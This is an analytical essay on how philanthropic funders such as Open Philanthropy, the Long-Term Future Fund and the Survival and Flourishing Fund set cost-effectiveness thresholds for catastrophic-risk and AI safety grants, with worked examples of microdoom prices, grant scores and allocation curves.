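Farm animal welfare has its own bar. For catastrophic risks, staff assign grants to the five tiers instead. The tiers only rank grants, so an outsider who knows that a grant is in tier 3 can't work out from that how many microdooms it removes, or how much better it is than a grant in tier 4.

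### Why catastrophic risk has a bar of its own

Open Philanthropy puts substantial money behind each worldview it finds highly plausible, a policy it calls worldview diversification. Cotra described three worldviews. The goal of the longtermist one is to protect the enormous number of people who might live in the future, mostly by reducing existential risk. The other two focus on the present and the next few generations and differ in whether animals count.

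Diminishing returns can't determine how to split money between worldviews. Within the longtermist worldview, they are a good reason to fund biosecurity as well as AI safety, because the best AI grants run out. But a longtermist who thinks the future is 10 to 30 orders of magnitude larger than the present will prefer a grant with even a small chance of protecting it to the best malaria grant. If there are no good grants of that kind this year, that longtermist can save the money for later.

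Cotra saw three ways to divide the budget and wanted to mix them. One resembles the Cross-Cause Fund's credence-weighted splitting. Another resembles the fund's MEC method, which would give everything to longtermism under most reasonable ways of comparing the worldviews.

Her third option was a "fairness agreement". If each worldview were given a third of the money before anyone knew what the world was like, the longtermists would agree to give up most of their share in a safe world in return for a larger share in a dangerous one. They would therefore give up most of it if the only existential risk turned out to be an asteroid with a one in 10 million chance of killing everyone. It is hard to decide what each side would have expected beforehand. Cotra suggested allocating perhaps a quarter of the money this way.

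Open Philanthropy also diversified for practical reasons, such as not wanting its whole reputation to depend on existential risk work, which offers little feedback. In another 80,000 Hours interview, *Alexander Berger on improving global health and wellbeing*, Berger argued for improving the world today in ways that people can identify. He was running the organisation by 2024.

When Cotra was interviewed, Open Philanthropy was moving from three worldviews towards 10 or 20 smaller "buckets", each with an estimate in its own units. Staff would then debate the qualities those estimates leave out, such as how good the feedback is and how easily grantmakers could fool themselves. Funding vaccine manufacturing does well on both. Paying unproven people to get a machine learning degree so they can try AI safety research does worse, so staff want a higher estimated return before they feel comfortable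 funding it.

A listener pointed out, in the comments collected under *Is eventually expanding beyond our solar system necessary*, that the buckets combine questions that have separate answers. Someone can care about both the far future and animals. Someone can also reject the idea that creating happy people is good and still want to prevent a permanent dictatorship. The listener later reported that Cotra basically agreed.

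Counting only people alive today also allows a common unit. Open Philanthropy renamed its "Longtermism" portfolio "Global Catastrophic Risks" because these risks could kill many people soon. If extinction would cost each of 8 billion people 40 DALYs, averting one microdoom would save 320,000 DALYs. At the global health bar of $50 per DALY, a funder could spend up to $16 million per microdoom, or $1.6 billion per 0.01 percentage point of risk. This conversion leaves out future generations, longtermists' reason for treating existential risk separately, but it shows whether a safety grant would pass the health bar without them.

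### The $200 trillion benchmark

Cotra wanted a fallback for catastrophic risks comparable to GiveDirectly, one large programme that could absorb billions of dollars without becoming much less effective. AI safety couldn't provide it in 2021 because so few people worked in the field that staff weren't sure they could find enough to fund. Biology was more suitable because laboratories and vaccine stockpiles are expensive and a large existing field could do the work.

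She chose research to speed up the response to new pathogens. At the time, it took between several months and a year to develop a vaccine or an antiviral and start distributing it. Her team thought heavy spending might cut this to a month or a few weeks, for example through tests that sequence a virus on the spot and vaccines that work against a whole family of viruses.

The estimate assumed that humanity would develop these abilities eventually, so funding could only make them arrive sooner. If they arrive in 2040 instead of 2041, the programme removes some fraction of one year's existential risk from pathogens. Cotra put the cost at roughly $200 trillion per world saved, which is $200 million per microdoom or $20 billion per 0.01 percentage point.

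She didn't give the inputs in the interview, but plausible ones can produce the same answer. Suppose pathogens pose an existential risk of 0.01% a year, the new technology would halve it, and $10 billion would bring the technology forward by a year. The programme would then remove 0.005 percentage points of risk, at a cost of $20 billion per 0.01 percentage point. The cost is inversely proportional to the annual risk, so someone who thinks the risk is ten times as high would get $2 billion.

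Cotra said that AI safety was probably more cost-effective. She had calculated the conservative $200 trillion figure mainly to find out whether the longtermist side could make good use of all of Open Philanthropy's money if it had to. The last dollar should therefore be more cost-effective than the figure implies. The estimate didn't change short-term spending, because staff were finding fewer good catastrophic-risk grants than they wanted to fund.

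If only present lives count, the benchmark of $200 million per microdoom is less cost-effective than malaria nets but more cost-effective than cash transfers. The conversion above gives $625 per DALY, a return of 160 times the cost, compared with Cotra's figure of about 100 times for GiveDirectly.

Later that month, Cotra (2021) said in *AMA*, a question-and-answer session on the Effective Altruism Forum, that she was working on AI threat models and on how much risk the last longtermist dollar would remove. The newer project was meant to be a best guess instead of a safe minimum, with the money split equally among ten interventions.

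### Why Linch's price was 200 times lower

Ten months after the interview, in *How many EA 2021 $s would you trade off against a 0.01%*, Linch commented on several prices above the comfortable $100 million. The table's last column shows how much risk $1 billion would remove at each price.

| Price per 0.01 percentage point | Per microdoom | Per world saved | Linch's view | Risk removed by $1 billion |
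|---|---|---|---|---|
| $100M | $1M | $1T | Fund it, if the estimate is solid | 0.1 points |
| $300M | $3M | $3T | Lean towards funding if it can't wait | 0.033 points |
| $1B | $10M | $10T | Lean against for now, but pay for research and early work | 0.01 points |
| Far above $10B | Far above $100M | Far above $100T | Don't fund | Far below 0.001 points |
| $20B (Cotra's benchmark) | $200M | $200T | – | 0.0005 points |

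Linch was confused by the gap, since Cotra's price seemed far too high compared with what Open Philanthropy was actually funding. But Linch wanted to know what funders should pay at the time, while Cotra wanted something that would still be worth buying after they had spent almost all their other money. One person in the thread guessed that effective altruists might have $50 billion in total. Spending all of it on risk reduction would remove 5 percentage points of risk at Linch's comfortable price and 0.025 points at Cotra's. Both prices could be right if the first few billion dollars reduce risk much more cheaply than the last few.

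The structure of Cotra's estimate also limits the possible benefit, because a programme that brings a technology forward by one year can remove at most one year of the risk. An AI safety grant that affects whether the first very capable systems are safe has no such limit, because it can change the outcome permanently.

Linch raised another possible explanation, that grantmakers were about 100 times less optimistic than Linch about reducing risks other than AI. Open Philanthropy's biosecurity team later became quite optimistic. Andrew Snyder-Beattie, who runs the biosecurity programme, later told 80,000 Hours about a plan that his team thinks could cut the worst biological risks by at least half, partly with measures that could be surprisingly cheap. If those risks came to 1% and the plan cost $5 billion (both figures are invented), halving them would cost $100 million per 0.01 percentage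 point. The high price in 2021 may therefore have reflected the programme Cotra chose more than biosecurity itself.

Linch's prices also had a weak basis. Linch worked backwards to $100 million from a project about which people had learned little new. A friend of Linch's got a similar or slightly lower price by dividing all the money in effective altruism by all the remaining risk and adjusting for the difference between average and marginal projects. Without that adjustment, $50 billion and a total risk of one in six give $30 million per 0.01 percentage point, assuming that the money would eliminate the risk entirely.

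In September 2022, Linch added that the figures were off the cuff and that the true cost was more likely to be higher than lower. Linch also worried that people would base large decisions on the figures and then cite one another as confirmation. Similar answers from several people in one small community are therefore weak evidence that the figures are right.

One respondent in the thread estimated what a 0.01-point reduction is worth instead of what it costs. They multiplied the world's population by a value per person per year and divided by a discount rate, which gave between $70 billion and $100 trillion. The respondent then realised that these figures are only upper limits on what a funder should pay.

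### The higher bar after FTX

The cryptocurrency exchange FTX collapsed in November 2022, along with its charitable arm, the FTX Future Fund. The Future Fund had been a large funder of work on AI risk and pandemics. In a 2024 letter for Open Philanthropy, Berger wrote that the fund's collapse had left a sizable gap in both fields. Open Philanthropy's own assets had also fallen by half, then recovered to three quarters of their former level. As in the example with eight grants, a funder with less money and more good applicants has to raise its bar. Open Philanthropy did so, and after an internal review it kept the higher bar while expanding its work on catastrophic risks.

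Open Philanthropy could raise the bar without putting a dollar value on a microdoom. A funder that sorts grants into tiers can move the cut-off, for example from tier 5 to tier 4. It can also sort past grants into the same tiers to see how much spending the stricter rule would have cut.

Berger argued that a fall in assets should reduce spending on global health more than spending on catastrophic risks, because health grants cluster more closely around their bar. Suppose all the health grants are 1 to 1.25 times as good as the health bar, while the catastrophic-risk grants are 1 to 20 times as good as theirs. If both bars rise by 20%, most of the health grants fail and nearly all of the catastrophic-risk grants still pass. This argument needs no common unit, since it compares each grant only with the bar for its own area. But it relies on the catastrophic-risk grants varying as much as estimated.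 If part of the estimated spread is error, some grants that seem well above the bar are really close to it.

Under the last-dollar rule, a funder should also spend less on a project when somebody else starts paying for it. One grantee described such a case in the comments on Berger's letter. While discussing an application with Open Philanthropy, the grantee received $200,000 through the Survival and Flourishing Fund, another funder of AI safety. Open Philanthropy then offered the amount in the grantee's lower budget minus $200,000. Open Philanthropy had broken no promise and could spend the money it saved on its next-best grant, but in effect the Survival and Flourishing Fund's $200,000 had gone to Open Philanthropy's priorities instead of the fund's own.

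If funders always do this, none of them has much reason to act first. A commenter who had advised other funders on grants preferred a compromise. If one funder thinks a group should have $1 million and another thinks $2 million, each would pay half of its own figure, and the group would get $1.5 million.

### When grantmakers are scarcer than money

By 2026, a shortage of people to investigate grants had replaced money as the main limit on Coefficient Giving's AI work. In May 2026, it expected to make about $1 billion in AI grants that year with money from Good Ventures, Tuna and Moskovitz's foundation, and more with money from other donors. That is more than the roughly $750 million a year that Open Philanthropy was giving across all causes when Berger wrote his 2024 letter. Coefficient Giving expected a new AI grantmaker to move more than $30 million in the first year, and perhaps more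 than $100 million. Without that hire, the money usually stayed in the bank for another year.

To include this in a bar, treat staff time as a second budget. A grant then has to do at least as much good as both the money and the hours would do elsewhere:

microdooms required = λ × cost + μ × hours,

where λ is what $1 million would achieve if the funder saved it for later, and μ is what an hour of staff time would add if the grantmaker spent it on other grants.

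As an invented example, suppose λ is 1 microdoom per $1 million, and a grantmaker works 1,500 hours a year and moves $30 million, or $20,000 an hour. If those grants remove 1.5 microdooms per $1 million, each $1 million does 0.5 microdooms more good than it would if saved. An hour of staff time therefore adds 0.01 microdooms, which is worth $10,000 at the bar. If unspent money keeps accumulating, saved money will do less good. In the last column of the table, λ has fallen to 0.5, so an hour adds 0.02 microdooms.

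| Grant | Cost | Staff hours | Microdooms required per $1M | The same if λ is 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small grant to a new applicant | $0.1M | 20 | 3.0 | 4.5 |
| Project that staff design and recruit a founder for | $5M | 400 | 1.8 | 2.1 |
| Renewal | $5M | 40 | 1.08 | 0.66 |
| Extra money for a group that staff know well | $10M | 10 | 1.01 | 0.52 |

If staff time were unlimited, all four grants would face a bar of 1. When it is scarce, a small grant has to be three times as good per dollar as a large one that takes little work. Small funds such as the Long-Term Future Fund, which has its own threshold, can still reasonably make grants that Coefficient Giving would skip.

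Coefficient Giving has nevertheless been moving towards the most labour-intensive kind of grant. Staff identify a gap, such as the lack of a credible scorecard for AI companies, then look for a founder and help start the project. They closed one open call for proposals partly to make time for this work. Based on the table's figures, this shift makes sense only if the new projects do at least two thirds more good per dollar than renewals.

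One critic, who has worked as a temporary grantmaker for the Survival and Flourishing Fund, doubted that staff time could be the real obstacle. He named five established organisations that he thought could each use another $10 million well. Coefficient Giving replied that a group it rates highly may still lack money because the group is trying to find other donors, because staff haven't had time to check whether it has room for more money, or because the extra spending would do some good but fall short of the bar.

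The last of these reasons is correct under the last-dollar rule, which means turning down many grants that do good. But the table supports the critic if staff already know the organisation. Checking a large top-up then takes few hours, and the bar it has to meet falls as unspent money grows. Staff would still need to find out whether the next $10 million would do nearly as much good as the last $10 million, which might take far longer than ten hours.

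The value of hiring another grantmaker depends on the same unknown. In the example, a grantmaker who moves $30 million a year removes an additional 15 microdooms, worth $15 million at the original bar. If the grants removed 1.1 microdooms per $1 million instead of 1.5, the grantmaker would remove an additional 3.

Staff also can't use a bar to predict what a donor will agree to fund, because Coefficient Giving recommends grants and the donors decide whether to make them. Good Ventures, for example, has said it isn't the right funder for some kinds of right-of-centre AI policy advocacy, so staff take those proposals to other donors.

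### Unpublished estimates and the case for judgement

Vasco Grilo, who later questioned the Cross-Cause Fund's figures for hens, commented on Berger's letter that Open Philanthropy must have estimates if it knows that health grants cluster around the bar, and that publishing them with little explanation would be better than not publishing them. He also calculated that campaigns for chicken welfare are 680 times as cost-effective as the global health bar requires. Open Philanthropy's communications staff referred him to an earlier statement about how it divides money between people and animals. Because it uses separate bars, the organisation can make grants without accepting or rebutting an estimate like his, although its split between the two causes implies some view of their relative cost-effectiveness.

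Open Philanthropy may have fewer estimates to publish for catastrophic risks. Cotra said that the team working on present-day causes used quantitative estimates far more than the longtermist team did. The present-day team could rank hundreds of options, such as reducing air pollution in India, by lives improved per dollar. The longtermist team had chosen problems that perhaps ten people in the world were working on, and it spent most of its effort finding anyone who would work on them. When there are only a few candidates, an exact estimate rarely changes which of them get funded.

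Cotra also said that too few people could check the numbers. At GiveWell, ten researchers could argue over an input and publish a spreadsheet with a column for each of them. At Open Philanthropy, two or three people might understand a topic like biosecurity, with only one of them deeply involved, so colleagues had to defer to them. Even the AI staff have often disagreed about which grants clear the bar, and they don't settle it by majority vote. Coefficient Giving now argues that its grantmakers have advantages over outsiders, including a decade of watching what earlier grants achieved and access to private information about grantees.

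These are good reasons to use judgement when choosing grants, but weaker reasons to keep the results private. A commenter on the 2026 hiring drive thought Open Philanthropy's early grant to OpenAI looked bad in hindsight, and wanted a public review of what went wrong. Without published ratings, outsiders can't tell whether staff had rated such a grant highly or knew it was a gamble that might backfire. Other donors also can't tell whether the weakest grant Coefficient Giving will accept reduces risk by 0.01 percentage points for $100 million or for $10 billion. They would need to know this to set their own bar.

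Publishing falsely precise figures wouldn't help them either, and Linch's worry about figures spreading by repetition would apply even more strongly to those from the field's largest funder. *Thresholds for funding existential risk interventions* argues for measuring intermediate results instead. It also recommends reducing a project's credit in proportion to the number of people or steps its success depends on. Coefficient Giving could publish the tier of each past grant, the intermediate result staff expected and whether that result occurred. This wouldn't require a price per microdoom, and Coefficient Giving could leave out confidential grants.

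## Funding thresholds at the Long-Term Future Fund

The Long-Term Future Fund published much of what Coefficient Giving keeps private, including the score an application needed to be funded and descriptions of grants close to that score. The fund opened in 2017 as part of EA Funds, a group of grantmaking funds that pool donations, and closed in 2026. It specialised in small grants to individuals and new projects, mostly on AI in its later years. Between March 2022 and March 2023, it received 878 applications and made 263 grants totalling about $9.1 million, an average of $34,600 each.

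### From a score to a decision

One fund manager, called the principal investigator, weighed each application's benefits, drawbacks and cost, and gave it a score from −5 to +5. Other managers could add their own scores. The fund approved the grant if the average score was above a threshold. According to the Long-Term Future Fund's August 2023 post *What Does a Marginal Grant at LTFF Look Like?*, the threshold was 2.0 until November 2022, then 2.5 until July 2023, and 2.9 when the post was written. An application with scores of 4, 2 and 2 averages 2.67, so it would have passed in June 2023 and failed in August.

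Most applications never got three scores. In *Reflections on my time on the Long-Term Future Fund*, Asya Bergal (2023) writes that by default one manager looked at an application and she, as chair, gave it a second look. The fund had received only 211 applications in 2020, and its managers worked part-time, generally three to ten hours a week. The "average" was therefore often one person's opinion, and two managers could easily differ by more than the 0.4 points between the old and new thresholds.

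Managers disagreed about which kinds of AI safety research were useful. Caleb Parikh, who ran EA Funds, said in the comments on Bergal's post that quite a few grants looked marginal to some managers and harmful to others. Averaging scores hides such disagreement, because scores of 5 and 0 have the same average as two scores of 2.5. The fund had a rule never to pay for a project it expected to do net harm, however much money the fund had.

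According to *Long-Term Future Fund Ask Us Anything (September 2023)* (Linch, calebp and colleagues, 2023), the fund tried to match Open Philanthropy's bar in 2021 and 2022. After FTX collapsed, Bergal estimated a new bar from the funding gaps and remaining money across all funders in the field. Linch (2023) estimated that funding everything above that bar would cost about $1 million a month. The bar later rose to 2.9 because the fund itself was short of cash. Managers held some applications that fell between the old and new bars while they waited for donations, and tried to pass others to different funders.

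The fund evened out its spending over months but generally not over years, so its threshold was higher in years when donations were low. Its managers didn't consider themselves experts on when to spend, and thought donors could invest unspent money better than the fund could. The threshold also depended on the number and quality of applications. Before November 2022, the threshold was 2.0 and the fund never spent as much as $7.5 million in six months. By August 2023, more and better applications were arriving, and keeping the threshold at 2.0 would have cost about $7.5 million every six months.

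### What more money would have bought

To write the August post, Parikh ranked the previous six months of applications by average score and added up their costs, starting with the highest-scoring. He and Linch Zhang then picked applications at random from each budget range, and Zhang combined these into fictional applications. (Zhang had asked in 2021 what people would pay for a 0.01% reduction in existential risk.) Each row of the table gives an AI safety grant that the fund could probably afford at that row's budget but not at the budget in the row above.

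| Raised over six months | Threshold | Additional grant | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| $100,000 | Above 2.9 | A year for a highly recommended PhD graduate in theoretical computer science to study new ways that advanced models fail | $55,000 |
| $1M | Above 2.9 | A year for a researcher with a machine learning PhD to develop a new way of interpreting what happens inside models | $120,000 |
| $5M | 2.5 | Nine months for a gifted recent master's graduate to work on safety evaluations with a senior researcher | $75,000 |
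| $7.5M | 2.0 | A year for a computer science PhD graduate, whose earlier grant had no substantial results, to move into the theory of how agents reason | $85,000 |
| $10M | Below 2.0 | Travel for a PhD student to present an alignment paper that managers don't think is particularly impactful | $2,000 |

The grants at the $100,000, $5 million and $7.5 million thresholds cost similar amounts, and each would support one researcher for most of a year. They differ in the evidence about that researcher. The first has a doctorate and strong recommendations, the second has promise and a senior colleague, and the third has little output to show from an earlier grant.

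In August 2023 the fund had about $1 million in reserves and firm pledges, so a new donation would have paid for people like the master's graduate. The fund published the list partly because donors tend to assume that their money pays for a charity's average work, or even its best. Raising the total to $5 million would have paid for about 116 more average-sized grants.

Zhang also said the hardest applicants to decide on were typically students or recent graduates of leading universities who wanted to do independent research. Often a mentor was enthusiastic about the project, but the managers weren't. Zhang thought the median application of this kind would score a bit below 2.5 and just above 2.0.

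The top and bottom rows of the table are the least reliable. Managers mainly tried to judge whether an application would reach the threshold, so they scored obvious acceptances and rejections less carefully. The fictional grants also leave out most of what managers knew about real applicants, which strongly influenced their decisions.

### On either side of the line

In November 2023, Parikh and Zhang described ten applications, totaling $467,000, that the fund had narrowly rejected for lack of money. One was $50,000 for a software engineer with seven years' experience to spend six months moving into technical AI safety. Another was $50,000 for nine months of work on lie detectors for language models, by someone whose earlier grant had gone fairly well but wasn't among the fund's top 5% for the year. A third was $130,000 for a year of independent alignment research.

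These were some of the most promising rejections, and the average rejection was worse. A reader who suggested also listing grants that had just passed was told that they looked much the same, with no sharp drop in quality at the funding threshold. A wrong decision near the threshold therefore did little harm, since it swapped one project for another about as good. But whether an applicant near the threshold got funded may have depended mostly on which manager read the application.

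Because the score accounted for cost, a project that fell short could pass with a smaller budget. Paying 20% less for the same work makes each dollar 25% more effective. The fund made lower offers fairly regularly, but many applicants had other options and wouldn't accept a cut of that size.

In November 2024, the Long-Term Future Fund published a similar list of nine projects, mixing narrow acceptances with narrow rejections. They ranged from $6,000 for weekend work on replacing parts of a language model with readable programs to $175,000 for three years of a PhD on predicting AI behaviour. The fund didn't say which projects had passed, as one commenter complained, or give the threshold. Several applicants seem more accomplished than those of 2023, with papers at major machine learning conferences, for example. The bar might have risen, or the difference might just reflect how the fund wrote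 its fictional descriptions.

### The matching offer

In August 2023, Open Philanthropy stopped giving the Long-Term Future Fund fixed grants. Instead, for six months it would add $2 to every $1 from other donors, up to a total of $3.5 million. The fund asked people to donate elsewhere if they thought another organisation's marginal work was better by a factor of "between 1x and 3x". The exact factor depended on their opinion of Open Philanthropy's marginal spending.

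The range follows from what Open Philanthropy would otherwise do with its $2. Let L be the good done by a marginal dollar at the Long-Term Future Fund, O the good done by a marginal dollar that Open Philanthropy keeps for other grants, and A the good done by a dollar at the donor's best alternative. Donating $1 to the fund gives it $3 and takes $2 from Open Philanthropy's other grants, so the net gain is

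3L − 2O.

The donor should give elsewhere if A is larger than this. Dividing by L shows that the donor breaks even when the alternative is 3 − 2(O/L) times as good as the fund.

| Value of Open Philanthropy's dollar relative to the fund's (O/L) | How many times as good the alternative must be |
|---|---|
| 0 | 3 |
| 0.5 | 2 |
| 0.8 | 1.4 |
| 1 | 1 |
| 1.25 | 0.5 |

The factor of 3 is right only for a donor who thinks Open Philanthropy's $2 would otherwise achieve nothing. Claire Zabel of Open Philanthropy wrote in the EA Funds announcement of the match that the money would probably have gone to other longtermist grants. For a donor who thought those grants were as good as the fund's, the match was no reason to donate, and for one who thought they were better, it was a reason not to. Zhang said in September that the fund's marginal grants were noticeably better than Open Philanthropy's at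 the time. If they were 25% better, O/L was 0.8 and the break-even point was 1.4.

This assumes that each donation brings in extra matching money. The match ran out once donors had given $1.75 million, which they did by 21 December, more than a month before the deadline. If some of the later donors would have given anyway, an extra dollar in August only used up matching money that would have gone to the fund later. In that case, the break-even point was 1, whatever Open Philanthropy's other grants were worth. Early donors still got money to the fund while good applications were waiting for it. They also couldn't have known that the match would run out, since Parikh expected only about $700,000 in donations without a special appeal.

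The cap also meant that the first fundraising target was too low. EA Funds said another $1.27 million from donors would close the gap, on top of an expected $720,000. Matching that $1.99 million in full would have taken $3.98 million, more than Open Philanthropy had offered. Linch later allowed for the cap and asked donors for $2.7 million in total. With $3.5 million from Open Philanthropy, that would have covered $6 million of grants and $200,000 of running costs. By 13 September, donors had given or firmly promised about $1.1 million. After matching, that was enough for all the projects in the $1 million tier and about half of those in the $5 million tier.

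### What a score of 2.5 doesn't reveal

The scores rank applications, as Open Philanthropy's tiers do, and the lists also show what the next dollar would fund. This is enough for a donor to choose between safety groups, but not to compare the fund with malaria nets, because the method includes no estimate of how likely a catastrophe is or how much a grant lowers the risk.

The $75,000 grant to the master's graduate would have to remove about 0.0023 microdooms to do as much good as GiveWell's bed nets, which avert a death for $4,100. This counts only the 8 billion people alive today. To meet the price Linch was comfortable with in 2021, $1 million per microdoom, the grant would have to remove 0.075 microdooms, or 33 times as much. A score of 2.5 is compatible with either figure or with no effect.

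An overall probability of catastrophe doesn't settle this. In the September discussion, Daniel Eth, one of the fund's managers, put his probability of doom at around 30%, or 300,000 microdooms. Someone who accepts that estimate still has to decide whether the grant removes one part in 4 million of the risk, as Linch's price requires, or one part in 130 million, enough to match the nets.

Eth also tried to value an alignment researcher. Funding one costs about $100,000 a year, and at a 10% discount rate, paying that forever is equivalent to $1 million now or $1.6 million in 2028. This is the cost of the least promising researcher funders would still support. It equals the value of that researcher's work only if funders have set their bar correctly, so it can't be used to check the bar. Another manager, Lauro Langosco, said his wild guess at the value was $500,000 to $10 million in 2028 money.

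Zhang conceded that good consequentialists would have detailed internal estimates of what their grants and rival funders' grants were worth, and said the fund wasn't competent enough to produce them. The fund could more easily have tested whether its scores ranked grants correctly by checking whether grants that scored 4 later turned out better than grants that scored 2.5, though this wouldn't have put a dollar value on a microdoom. In 2023, EA Funds was working with outside investigators to evaluate past grants, mainly to compare them with Open Philanthropy's and to find out which types of grant had done best.

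### The closure in 2026

EA Funds' *Closing the LTFF, Spending Down Funds, and a New AI Fund* announced that the managers were stepping back and the fund would close. Of the roughly $3.7 million remaining, about $2.8 million was for existing applicants and other longtermist projects, mostly through Lightcone Commons, a new platform that uses the Survival and Flourishing Fund's allocation method. The other $0.9 million was for a successor, the Transformative AI Fund. The managers expected to spend the remaining money without significantly lowering their funding bar, but didn't say what score the bar now corresponded to.

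Parikh said he left partly because other funders now made many small AI safety grants, the managers had other valuable work to do, and some of the grants he was most excited about created legal risks for the charity that housed the fund. He also doubted that evaluators' time was the largest obstacle to spending billions of dollars well, although Coefficient Giving has described a shortage of grantmakers as its main limit. He thought it mattered more for people in AI safety to notice important ideas that others had missed and act on them quickly.

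According to EA Funds, the new fund has a full-time team, about $1 million to start with, and a typical grant size below $150,000. It has promised quarterly reports on its grants, the first before the end of 2026, but hasn't announced a threshold. The old threshold would be of little use to it, because a score of 2.5 had meaning only to the people who gave the scores. Parikh wanted a new name for a similar reason. He thought the old fund's record mostly reflected particular people's judgement. Giving What We Can's *Our plans for the Risks and Resilience Fund* says that its assessment of the old fund can't be applied to the new one, which it plans to evaluate in early 2027.

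## Marginal value curves at the Survival and Flourishing Fund

The Survival and Flourishing Fund runs grant rounds for Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype who has funded AI safety work for many years. For each applicant, evaluators enter a curve showing how valuable each further dollar would be, and an algorithm uses the curves to divide the money. At the Long-Term Future Fund, a score of 2.5 helped managers decide whether to make a grant of a given size, but it didn't show whether twice the money would do twice the good.

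Tallinn developed the S-process with Andrew Critch and Oliver Habryka, according to the Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF’s “S-process” for making grant recommendations*. The S stands for simulation, because participants use an app that simulates how the money would be divided.

### From application to grant

Applicants normally need a small advance, called a speculation grant, to be sure of a place in the round. The evaluators, called recommenders, can also add applications, but the Survival and Flourishing Fund says this is rare. The fund draws up a list of possible recommenders with Tallinn. In 2025 there were twelve recommenders, with six on the Main Track and three on each of two smaller tracks for projects that support freedom or fairness. Recommenders have to skim every application that has an advance, but they don't have time to study them all.

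The recommenders then hold a series of meetings. According to one recommender's account of an earlier round, the group began by voting on conflicts of interest and finding out who wanted to investigate which applicants. People with a conflict could answer questions about an organisation but couldn't fund it. Recommenders revise their curves as they talk, and the curves become final when the last meeting ends.

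Tallinn also enters curves, which show how much he values deferring to each recommender and so determine how much money each recommender directs, according to the Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF-2025 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2025). He can adjust the final amounts and make grants that the process didn't recommend. A whole round takes six to eight months.

### Two applicants and $600,000

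Suppose a recommender called Ana has $600,000 to divide between two applicants, X and Y. She thinks the first $1,000 for X is worth 10 points, and that the value of each further $1,000 falls in a straight line to zero at $500,000. For Y, she thinks the value falls in a straight line from 6 points to zero at $1 million.

The algorithm gives each dollar to whichever applicant has the higher marginal value at that point. X gets the first $200,000, which brings its marginal value down to 6. From then on both applicants receive money, and their marginal values fall together. If m is the level they reach, the grants are

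X = $500,000 × (1 − m/10) and Y = $1,000,000 × (1 − m/6).

The two amounts must add up to $600,000, so m ≈ 4.15. X gets about $292,000 and Y about $308,000. Moving $1,000 from either one to the other would reduce the total value.

Ana's points have no fixed unit, so multiplying all her numbers by ten wouldn't change her grants. She can therefore use the curves to divide a budget without estimating existential risk, but like the Long-Term Future Fund's scores, the curves don't give a price per microdoom.

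### Adding a second recommender

Ben is less keen on X. His curve for X starts at 2 and his curve for Y starts at 14, and they reach zero at the same amounts as Ana's. If he directed the whole $600,000, he would give it all to Y. If Tallinn's curves for the two recommenders are identical, each directs $300,000. The outcome then depends on whether a recommender's curve accounts for money the other has already given, which the 2025 announcement doesn't specify.

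| Who decides | X | Y |
|---|---|---|
| Ana directs all the money | $292,000 | $308,000 |
| Ben directs all the money | $0 | $600,000 |
| Each directs half and ignores the other's grants | $223,000 | $377,000 |
| Each directs half and counts the other's grants | $292,000 | $308,000 |
| One allocation using the average of their curves | $91,000 | $509,000 |

If the recommenders count each other's grants, Ben has no effect on the result. He gives his $300,000 to Y, so Ana only has to add $8,000 to reach the total she wanted for Y, and she spends the rest on X. Ben would affect the result only if he directed more than $308,000.

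If they ignore each other's grants, Ana has a reason to misreport. She can claim that Y is worthless, so that all her money goes to X and each applicant ends up with $300,000. Her real curves rate that split above the one honest reporting would produce. If they count each other's grants, she no longer has this incentive, because honest reporting already produces the split she likes best.

Tallinn's curves work the same way as Ana's. If his curve for Ana started at 10 and his curve for Ben at 5, with both reaching zero at $1 million, Ana would direct $533,000 and Ben $67,000.

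The last row of the table resembles the Synthetic Mean Recommender, a simulated thirteenth recommender that uses the average of everyone's curves. In 2025 the Survival and Flourishing Fund weighted this average so that each person had equal influence. Without weighting of this kind, Ben could dominate the average by multiplying all his numbers by ten. Even with the weighting, a recommender could exaggerate how much better their favourites are than the rest. The fund's announcements for 2024 and 2025 mention no cases of strategic reporting, though it would be hard to detect from the final grants.

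### Speculation grants and matching pledges

A six-month round is too slow for some applicants, so the advances also serve as emergency money. The fund picked about 20 volunteers in 2022 and gave them budgets totalling about $4 million, according to its *Ongoing Speculation Grant Announcement*. In an example from *SFF's Speculation Grants Program*, a volunteer called Alice grants $50,000 of her $200,000 budget to the Beta Institute. The fund later subtracts $50,000 from the S-process recommendation for the institute. It also raises or lowers Alice's budget according to the value the S-process assigns to her grant.

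Since 2025, applicants have also been able to ask for part of their money as a matching pledge, which Tallinn pays only as other donors give. The applicant chooses a rate between $0.25 and $4 from Tallinn for each outside dollar. In return, the algorithm favours the application. The Survival and Flourishing Fund's *Matching grants for fundraising outside of the S-Process* describes the calculation:

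1. Divide the money as if there were no matching.
2. Work out the value of each applicant's share, with and without the outside donations that the pledge should attract.
3. Divide the first value by the second to get a "leverage multiplier".
4. Multiply every recommender's curve for that applicant by the multiplier, and divide the money again.

Suppose Ana is the only recommender and X asks for all its money as a pledge at a rate of one to one. Its original $292,000 is worth 2,069 points. With the same amount from other donors, X would have $585,000, which is more than the $500,000 Ana thinks it can use, so the total is worth 2,500 points. The multiplier is 2,500/2,069, or about 1.21. X's curve now starts at 12.1, and its share rises to $321,000, with the whole increase coming from Y's share. At a rate of four to one, X would need much less outside money, and its multiplier would be only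 1.12.

As a result, if donors match the whole pledge, X ends up with $642,000, $142,000 more than Ana thinks it can use. Tallinn could correct this manually, and an applicant can limit its pledge by setting a lower fundraising target.

The larger doubt, as with Open Philanthropy's match for the Long-Term Future Fund, is whether the outside money is additional. Tallinn's pledges also cover donations that donors promised before the pledge or made without knowing about it. Donations that would have arrived anyway shouldn't raise the applicant's curve.

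### The 2025 round and plans for 2026

In 2025 the fund recommended $34.33 million, well above its advance estimate of $10 million to $20 million. About $9.7 million of this was in matching pledges, some of which require a lot of fundraising. The Centre for the Governance of AI, for example, has to raise almost $2.8 million to claim its full $696,000.

An outside analyst looked briefly at the websites of the 89 recommended organisations, sorted them by cause, and classed 86% of the money as going to AI and 7.5% to biosecurity. Some organisations work on several causes, so the AI figure is the midpoint of two estimates. Counting only organisations that clearly work mainly on AI gives 82%, and counting all the money of every organisation that does some AI work gives 89%. The analyst didn't claim that every classification was correct but would have been very surprised if corrections changed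 any share by more than a few percentage points.

The recommenders' shares changed a great deal from 2024. The 2024 figures come from the Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF-2024 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2024).

| Money directed by | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Main Track (six people) | $11.78M | $14.97M |
| Freedom Track (three people) | $3.29M | $13.99M |
| Fairness Track (three people) | $2.26M | $1.80M |
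| Synthetic Mean Recommender | $1.69M | $3.58M |

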